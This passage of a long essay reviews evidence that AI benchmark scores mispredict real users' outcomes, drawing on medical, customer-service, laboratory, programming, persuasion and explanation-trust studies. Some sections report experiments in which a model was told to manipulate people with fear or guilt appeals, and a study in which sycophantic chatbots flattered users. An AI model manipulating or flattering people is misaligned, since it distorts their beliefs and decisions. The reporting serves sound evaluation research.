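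Simulated patients should be a closer test, because they involve a conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, then ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario. On average, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with 95% for the models alone. This drop was roughly half the size of the drop with real people.

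Simulated patients' success did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating people's success on a scenario to that of simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that people also did 10 points better on a scenario where simulated patients did 10 points better, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With only ten scenarios per line, the margins of error were large (between 0.29 and 0.51), so the data rule out a slope of 1 but not a weak relationship. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33.

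Simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge even when told it has none, and that knowledge probably helps it mention the relevant symptoms and recognise a good suggestion.

### How far the medical result reaches

The participants read about illnesses they did not have. Real patients in pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave more out, so it is unclear whether they would do better or worse. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones. The control group had access to a good public website, so the same models might help people more in a country without one.

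Another limit is that the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have since become much better at medical questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The 2024 models already named conditions correctly 95% of the time on their own, so better medical knowledge could add very little there. Improvement would have to come from the conversation, for example from a model that asks about missing symptoms. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown.

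### When ordinary exam questions become conversations

The gap between a model's score and its users' results also depends on how researchers test the model alone. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the multiple-choice test MMLU. People recruited online answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

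Evaluators usually run MMLU by making the model reply with a single letter. Scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the model write a normal answer and then extracted its choice, the difference fell to 10 points. The unrealistic answer format therefore accounted for about half of the gap, and a developer can fix it without recruiting participants.

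People using GPT-4o did better on high-school and college mathematics than they did alone, but worse than GPT-4o did by itself. People using Llama did not do worse in mathematics than Llama did by itself. According to Chang and colleagues, people lowered accuracy by asking questions more ambiguously than the benchmark's full text does, but raised it by catching some of the model's mistakes, and Llama made more of them.

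As a result, the choice of model mattered less to users than the benchmark suggested. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the models worked alone. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves.

A model's success on a question also poorly predicted its users' success on it. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the model alone and people using it had the same chance of getting each question right. They then trained a simulated user on part of their data, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions it had not seen. But a developer has to run a large user study first to get such data, and the full dataset in this case contains 7,336 conversations with real people.

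### Simulated customers

Much of the research on simulated users relies on τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a keyboard or rebook a flight. The agent talks to the customer and changes records in a database, and a program checks whether the final records are correct. The shopping requests that Seshadri and colleagues gave their participants came from τ-bench.

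In an initial experiment without human participants, only the model that played the customer changed. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. With each customer, success rates varied by 3 to 4 points across only three runs, so part of the 9-point difference may be chance. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the public tasks during training. Even so, two laboratories could report noticeably different scores for the same agent because they used different simulated customers.

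For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded with simulated customers 50% of the time on average. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. Its success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was within one point of the rate for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap between the two groups grew to 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

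The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Because they selected participants by race and dialect together, they cannot tell whether the agent had trouble with the dialect or the groups differed in some other way. Either way, a developer who tested only with simulated customers would have missed that the agent worked less well for some people.

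Giving the simulated customer an identity did not reliably make its results more like those of real participants. When the researchers gave it a typical Indian name and a home in Mumbai, its results came closer to those of Indian participants. The same approach made the results less like those of Kenyan participants and hardly changed the fit for Nigerians.

### Does simulation underestimate success on hard tasks?

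Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderate tasks look easier. The agent succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time on the three tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer. On the three tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

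The problem with this comparison is that the researchers sorted the tasks by their simulated results, using only five conversations per task. If the agent would succeed on a task 20% of the time over many conversations, it would still have a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of failing all five, and the task would then count as one with 0% success. The agent would probably do better on such tasks in any new set of conversations, even with the same simulated customers, an effect called regression to the mean.

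A rough calculation shows how much of the pattern this could explain. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with k successes in five conversations has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7. If easy tasks are more common, as the agent's average success rate of 68% on all 115 retail tasks suggests, a simple distribution weighted toward higher rates gives (k + 2)/8.

| Success in five simulated conversations | Expected if rates are evenly spread | Expected if easy tasks are more common | With American participants |
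|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 25% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 57% | 63% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean could therefore account for about half to four fifths of the difference on the hardest tasks. With only three such tasks, the rest is too small to support much of a conclusion. Regression to the mean explains almost none of the difference on moderate tasks, where people did seem to have more trouble than simulated customers. But there were only three moderate tasks too, so one confusing set of instructions could have had a large effect.

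Another result in the paper also suggests that the difficulty levels were unstable. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level. The researchers take this as a sign that difficulty depends on how the simulated customer behaves. But if true rates are evenly spread, about 11 tasks should move even with unchanged instructions.

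The same problem inflates the study's main measure of error, the average gap between simulated and human success across the six levels, which was 15.1 points for American participants. If success rates were evenly spread, the gap would be at least 8.6 points even for simulated customers that behaved exactly like people. The difference between dialect groups is more reliable, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results. They could avoid the problem by sorting the tasks using one set of simulated conversations and comparing people with a second set.

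### How simulated users behave

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on τ-bench, with 451 people, all 165 retail and airline tasks, and 31 models as simulated customers. They based each task's difficulty level on the agent's average success with all the simulated customers, which is more stable than basing it on five conversations with one model.

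The User-Sim Index, an overall score from 0 to 100, averages six comparisons between simulated users and people. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at once, requests for clarification, and reactions to the agent's errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and users' ratings of the conversation. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. GPT-5.1, for example, scored slightly lower than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human did worse, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2.

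The simulated customers fell short mostly in style and ratings. They were too cooperative and gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, where a person might have objected. They also rated the agent higher than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

Simulated customers came much closer to people on the agent's success rate. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with each other, success rates at the same difficulty differed by 8.1 points on average. With GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the difference from people was 9.6 points, and with the worst model in the paper's main table it was 22. The best simulated customers therefore predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people would have, though Zhou and colleagues still find that simulation tends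 to make tasks too easy. The index weights its six parts equally, so a developer who only wants to estimate success should look at the success-rate part rather than the total.

Similar differences in behaviour appear outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, 2025) collected 2,124 conversations with people and 1,856 with simulated users about travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People usually worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because people talked to models from several companies and simulated users talked only to OpenAI's.

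It is also difficult to measure how human a simulated user sounds. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that messages that model judges rated as realistic could still differ from people's in how varied their vocabulary was. Changing the judge sometimes changed the ranking of simulated users with similar scores.

The people in these experiments only approximate real customers. *Lost in Simulation*, the shopping study, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. It attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. But the participants were following written instructions about someone else's order. A person who misreads "clicky switches" in the instructions makes a mistake that a customer who wants that keyboard would not. Role-play may therefore explain some of the difference between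 people and simulated customers, in which case the results make real customers look less successful than they are.

### The case for simulation

A simulated user can be useful without being accurate in every respect. A developer choosing between two chatbots mainly needs to know which one users would prefer, and a simulated user that rates both too highly may still rank them correctly. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested this with 909 conversations in which language models tutored people in mathematics or helped them write documents. Simulated users given a profile of a person's background and way of writing did best, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings on both tasks.

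If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a simulated user whose ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with people's would put about three out of four pairs in the same order as people do. This is enough to separate a good assistant from a poor one, but not to choose reliably between two similar ones. The researchers then used their best simulated users to rate 18 assistants, which would have required hundreds more conversations if done with people.

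This result does not contradict the medical experiment, because *SimulatorArena* compared simulated and human opinions of an assistant, whereas Bean and colleagues compared whether simulated and real users reached the right answer. The medical simulation also used the same brief instructions for every patient, without profiles. Better profiles might have improved it, although the mixed results with names and cities in the shopping study are a reason for caution.

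The developer of the discharge chatbot could use simulated patients to find conversations in which it forgets the dose or contradicts the letter, then fix these faults before asking real patients to take part.

### Novices in a laboratory and experienced programmers

When a task involves physical work, users can also fail to carry out a model's advice correctly. Language models score highly on tests of biological knowledge, which has raised the concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

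Four participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). These counts are too small to support strong conclusions about success on the whole sequence. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A combined analysis estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

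The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence about a moderate one. With about 76 people per group, it could have detected a fivefold rise from 5% but would probably have missed a doubling. It used models from mid-2025, and no similar laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. A newer model might help more, especially if it can identify what went wrong in an experiment from photographs.

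METR's 2025 experiment studied experts instead of novices. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the experiment they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools' benchmark scores would not have revealed the slowdown, and a questionnaire alone would have led to a confident but wrong conclusion, because the participants could not compare each task with the same task done without AI. The finding applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. METR thinks that AI has become more helpful to programmers since then, but recruitment problems in its second experiment prevented a reliable estimate.

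### Persuasion and manipulation

AI's effect on people is much stronger in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint, but the donation result is convincing because participants gave up money rather than just saying they agreed.

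The contrast with the medical experiment makes sense because much less can go wrong between the model's output and its effect in a persuasive conversation. The model already has a position to argue for, and the participant only needs to respond to what it writes. In the medical experiment, participants had to describe the right symptoms, pick out the right suggestion and remember it for the final answer.

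Even so, the effect can be hard to predict from the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to change their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive. The control group read cards that also favoured one side.

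The researchers measured changes in belief and whether people then acted, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They also used a model judge to look for manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. The judge flagged them in 30.3% of the model's messages when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet for public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Both changed beliefs more often than the cards did.

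The number of manipulative messages did not predict how much influence the model would have. In earlier experiments by Hackenburg's group, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, the amount of factual information in a model's messages mattered more than tailoring them to the person, which may explain why. A developer who only counted manipulative messages would have concluded that the second version was much safer. It may be less objectionable, since a person who changes their mind because of facts and reasons has not been manipulated.

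People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because someone was already resisting.

AI had the largest effect on investment choices and the smallest on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Those cards looked like reviews from other users, so they may have been unusually convincing. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real people, so simulation would have overstated this part of the risk.

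### When a model-only score can stand in for a test with users

These experiments suggest that a model-only score is most likely to overstate users' results when the test gives the model something that users would have to provide. In the medical experiment, this was a complete and relevant description of the symptoms. Scores are also likely to be too high when users must choose between several suggestions or carry out skilled work. A developer can check for these problems before recruiting anyone by listing what the model receives in the test and asking whether a user would type it.

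A score can understate the model's effect when it measures a feature of the text that the effect does not depend on, as the count of manipulative techniques did. It can also understate how well a weak model works in practice if users notice its mistakes, which depends on the task. Many people can spot a faulty step in a simple calculation, but a patient usually can't tell that a fluent explanation gives the wrong dose.

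The score and the users' results sometimes agree, but the agreement may not hold for another model or group of users, so a developer would need to check again. Llama's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed when people used it, because they introduced about as many errors as they caught. A better model would leave fewer errors to catch, so the same users could fall below the model's own score, as happened with GPT-4o. The simulated shoppers matched the average for one group of Americans but were 11 points too high for another.

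Model-only tests are more reliable for rejecting a system than for approving it. If the discharge chatbot states the wrong dose even when given the whole letter, the developer can reject it without recruiting patients, because it is unlikely to help them. But even if it states the right dose in every test, the developer still has to observe patients using it to learn how many tablets they take.

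## Trust experiments: what goes unseen when users are not tested

Developers often claim that an explanation, a citation or a confidence score "increases trust" without testing this on users. The claim rests on the assumption that people trust an AI system more when they can see how it works, which Kästner and colleagues have called the explainability-trust hypothesis. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, found this assumption in many studies of explainable AI. It also pointed out that explanations can reveal faults users would otherwise miss, which should lower their trust.

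Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Twenty wanted to enhance trust, but only four of the 34 ran a user study. At least 16 of the 20 therefore tried to enhance trust without a study that could show whether they had. The survey is small, but its result is consistent with the low share of published explainability papers that include user studies.

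### What an untested trust claim leaves open

Suppose the developer of the discharge chatbot prints the relevant sentence of the hospital's letter under each answer and claims that this increases trust. The patient may never read the sentence. If he does, he may not understand "furosemide 80 mg od" ("od" is medical shorthand for once a day). He may understand it and still take one tablet. If the sentence changes what he does, it may make him more likely to follow the chatbot when it is wrong.

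Users can notice an explanation without changing their behaviour much. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye-tracking showed that when the software offered an explanation, people looked at it and spent less time looking at the shift plan. Four participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted, how confident they were in their decisions or how they scored the system on questionnaires, though a modest effect could have gone undetected.

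People can also trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method by which software chooses the next settings to try. Scores on a trust questionnaire rose whether the explanation was a picture, a set of rules or ordinary text. But scores on its questions about how understandable and predictable the system seemed did not rise consistently.

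Explanations do not always increase trust, even when it is measured by questionnaire. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants trusted systems without explanations most, and a system's accuracy affected their trust more than its explanations did. The explanations were minimal, so richer ones might have led to more trust.

### More reliance and more mistakes

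Suppose the chatbot answers yes-or-no questions about the tablets in a patient's cupboard, such as "Do I still take this one?", and is right 80% of the time. Patients follow its advice 95% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. After the developer adds an explanation, these rates rise to 98% and 90%. Because there are only two possible answers, a patient who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

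| | Right advice followed (of 800) | Wrong advice followed (of 200) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 760 | 140 | 900 (90%) | 820 (82%) |
| With explanation | 784 | 180 | 964 (96%) | 804 (80.4%) |

With the explanation, users make 24 more correct decisions when the chatbot is right and 40 fewer when it is wrong. A developer who measured only reliance would report a success, and one who gave users a trust questionnaire probably would too.

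The result depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If p is the share of its advice that is right, then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

In the example this is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6 percentage points. If patients reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 98% of the time, the explanation would raise accuracy by about 2.5 points. The explanation breaks even when the chatbot is right about 87% of the time. An explanation that "increases trust" can therefore be an improvement or a new danger, and a developer needs both rates to tell which. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, so the break-even point would be higher if following wrong advice did more harm than ignoring right advice.

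The gap between the two rates measures how well patients distinguish right advice from wrong. In the example, the explanation narrows the gap from 25 points to 8, so patients become worse at this even when the chatbot is accurate enough for their overall results to improve.

### How well people judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of discrimination in 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the help of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others judged the answers a version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions.

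The discrimination score is, in effect, how often a participant considered a randomly chosen right answer more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore produced useful information about their likely mistakes, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

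Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Someone with a realistic idea of a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on this set. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a wide range of model confidence should make that easier.

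A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting wrong answers. Their discrimination score was about the same with long explanations (54%) as with the shortest ones (57%).

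Stated uncertainty worked better. People gave an answer a lower chance of being correct when the model wrote that it was not sure, and their estimates tracked correctness more closely when this wording matched the model's own confidence. Steyvers and his co-authors calculated the effect of matched wording by keeping only the responses in which the two already matched, and did not test it on a new group.

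However, better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A patient who reads "I am not sure about this dose" can phone the pharmacy, so stated uncertainty may be more useful in practice than it was in this experiment.

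The models are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty more accurately. The effect of explanation length is more likely to last because it is a finding about readers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may worsen this effect, because raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations and training then leads models to write more of them.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

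An older pair of experiments shows that trust ratings can lead a developer to choose the wrong design. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients and was right about 18 plates. It explained each judgement either by showing four plates it considered similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

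In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, a common proxy task. In the other, 102 people judged the plates themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust from 1 to 5, when predicting the AI's decision | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust from 1 to 5, when making their own decision | 3.44 | 3.68 |
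| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed them photographs of similar plates. Those who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, although they were much worse at catching its mistakes with the list. The photographs probably helped because they let people check the AI's work. For example, when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, participants could compare its photographs of fries with the plate they were judging.

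Explanations of both kinds still seemed to help overall. Participants made 46% of decisions correctly without AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. But anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The gain from 68% to 74% is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the group that saw recommendations without explanations had only 19 people and the significance test treated each person's 24 answers as independent. Buçinca and colleagues did repeat both experiments and got the same main results.

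Watching people closely can change the result too. The researchers asked 11 further participants to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, a common method for finding problems in a design. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention than they would have in silence.

### Newer tests with right and wrong advice

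More recent experiments report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer first and could then switch to the AI's. The paper breaks the results down by type of explanation and by whether participants said they had experience with AI.

| Explanation and participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
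|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Bar charts, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones when they read text, but with bar charts they switched slightly more often to wrong suggestions than to right ones. These are subgroups of one experiment, so small differences may be due to chance. The results still show why a developer shouldn't test an explanation only on colleagues, who almost all have experience with AI.

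Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not improve the rate at which they overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The AI was right 75% of the time, so by the formula above, accuracy should rise by about 3 points. Explanations did improve accuracy in the experiment, because people followed the AI more often, without getting better at noticing its errors.

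Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They followed its overall advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, even though the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not they agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions. Mishra and her co-authors describe agreement as a persuasive cue, but the participants may have been following the sensible rule that two sources are usually more reliable when they agree. Nobody had told them that this AI was an exception. Ignoring the conflicts is harder to defend, since the same rule would call for more caution there.

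Mishra and colleagues also summarise two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. One found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations helped no more than showing the AI's prediction alone. The other, by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors (2024), covers 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. These losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better when people used AI to create content.

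An average across so many different tasks can't predict how one explanation will work, but it does undermine the assumption that a person and an accurate AI will automatically correct each other's mistakes. That requires the person to recognise when the AI is wrong. Research cited by Mishra and her co-authors suggests that reliance depends more on whether people can check a claim for themselves than on whether it comes with an explanation.

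### Placebo explanations and unread citations

An explanation may reassure people simply by being there. Psychologists have known of this effect at least since a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people asked others to let them use a photocopier first. When the favour was small, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one. A similarly empty "placebo" explanation for the discharge chatbot might be "This answer is based on an analysis of your letter", which would not help the patient judge whether the dose is right.

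Experiments with placebo explanations of AI, which are empty of real information, have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which placebo explanations strongly raised agreement with an AI system compared with no explanation. In another, they reduced participants' uncertainty and raised trust, but only when participants thought a person rather than a machine had written them. Developers therefore need to include a placebo explanation in their own experiments to learn whether it reassures users, and most user studies of explainable AI don't include one.

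*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did include a placebo, but used language models as the readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged another model's forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without written explanations that had scored highly in earlier tests. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The placebo indicated that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the judges' confidence. When the forecasting model received abnormal data, explanations seemed to make the judges less likely to flag its predictions as unreliable. These results are a reason to run the experiment with people, who may react differently.

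In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, relevant citations or random citations. Citations raised reported trust even when they were random. People who had checked the citations reported less trust.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, found that participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation is weak and doesn't show that trust causes people to stop checking. But a citation protects readers from a wrong answer only if they open it, and developers who use citations to raise trust may be discouraging readers from doing so. Researchers would learn more by recording how many people open the source, and what they do when it contradicts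 the answer, than by asking whether they find the citation reassuring.

### Trust in a chatbot that agrees

People may also trust a chatbot more because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts with others. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. Those who got flattering responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

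The experiments measured what people intended to do, so we don't know how many later apologised. There is also no definitive way to judge who is right in a quarrel, and some participants may have been. Still, a developer choosing between the two chatbots by users' trust, satisfaction or intention to return would have picked the flattering one, whichever of these measures they used.

The man with the discharge letter could face the same problem if his knee hurts and he asks whether one ibuprofen would really matter. He may rate a chatbot that replies "You know your own body best" higher than one that repeats the hospital's instruction to stop taking it.

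### The objection that user studies measure trust badly

Running more user studies may not help much if many of them only ask people how much they trust a system. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found higher trust when people could explore how different inputs would change the AI's decision, but acknowledged that relying on self-reported trust limits its conclusions. Researchers also disagree on what the questionnaires measure. *Show me the evidence* treats its participants' answers as a measure of trust, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same figures as a measure of subjective reliance.

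Many user studies also draw broad conclusions from samples whose size they don't justify. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022 and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Of the papers that generalised this way, 85% had not justified their sample size. The rule for overgeneralising was strict, since a single broad claim counted even if the paper was careful elsewhere. Papers that justified their sample size had larger samples, so asking researchers for a reason may improve the studies.

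The objection is correct about much of the literature, but it is a reason to run better user studies rather than tests without users, which can't measure reliance at all. Questionnaires can also help explain why people acted as they did. They may help predict whether people will use a system, which matters because a patient who distrusts a reliable chatbot and never opens it doesn't benefit from its accuracy.

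### An experiment that could test the claim

For the discharge chatbot, a fair test of the quoted sentence would measure how people decide on advice that the researchers already know is right or wrong. The researchers could invent ten letters, each with a yes-or-no question about a tablet, and have a pharmacist check the chatbot's answers. They would then choose eight right answers and two wrong ones, preferably errors the chatbot has made. Volunteers can imagine being the patient without risking a wrong dose, as long as the researchers tell them afterwards which answers were wrong.

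*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, notes that many include a condition without explanations as a baseline. Here, the researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to one of three groups:

- The control group sees only the chatbot's answer.
- The placebo group also sees a sentence of similar length from the letter that has no bearing on the question, such as the date of the next appointment.
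- The explanation group also sees the sentence on which the chatbot should have based its answer.

The main outcome is how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, with a trust questionnaire at the end for comparison. Suppose the control group follows wrong advice 70% of the time, and the placebo and relevant-sentence groups both follow it 85% of the time. Then the extra text reassured people, and its content made no difference. If the rate is 85% with the placebo but 50% with the relevant sentence, the content is helping people catch errors.

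The researchers still have to check how often people follow correct advice. If the relevant sentence also cut that rate from 95% to 80%, accuracy would fall from 82% to 74%, because people would have become more suspicious of all the advice.

The number of participants needed depends mostly on the wrong advice, because each participant responds to only two pieces of it. By the formula used for the earlier discharge study, detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in how often people follow wrong advice takes about 330 responses to wrong advice per group. If the two responses from each participant have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs about 200 people per group, or 600 in total. Paying them $12 an hour for 20 minutes each would cost $2,400.

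Using five wrong answers in ten would reduce the number of people needed to about 120 per group, but volunteers might notice that the chatbot is unreliable and become more careful than real patients would be. Asking volunteers to decide before they see the chatbot's answer, as most experiments on appropriate reliance do, can also make them examine the advice more closely than a patient at home, who would usually ask the chatbot first.

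The experiment tests whether a sentence from the letter improves decisions about answers known to be right or wrong, which is much more specific than testing whether it "increases trust". Finding out whether patients act on those decisions would still require a study at home.

### Explanations meant for engineers

Many researchers who develop explanation methods can reply that they never made claims about users. An engineer may want to know which part of the discharge letter led the chatbot to a wrong dose so that she can fix the fault. She does not need to know whether patients would trust the explanation. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents named debugging as a goal, and 26 said that explanation methods had been moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues also exempt from their criticism work on the inner workings of models that is mainly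 intended to advance scientific understanding.

This is a good reply when a paper keeps to that purpose. Researchers who identify which internal component makes a model skip the second page of a letter can test their finding by switching the component off, without involving patients. The reply is weaker when the paper's introduction also includes a promise to make AI trustworthy for doctors or the public. At least four of the 34 respondents named both trust and debugging as goals for the same project, and success at debugging would not show that they had achieved trust.

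Experiments can also test whether explanations help people debug. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name the decision it is meant to improve, and lists debugging among the possible uses. The most direct test compares people who have the explanation with people who have only the model's prediction and the same facts about the case. For a debugging tool, a developer could plant a known fault in several versions of the chatbot and measure how quickly engineers find it with and without the tool. Reports that a tool was helpful are weaker evidence, especially since 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

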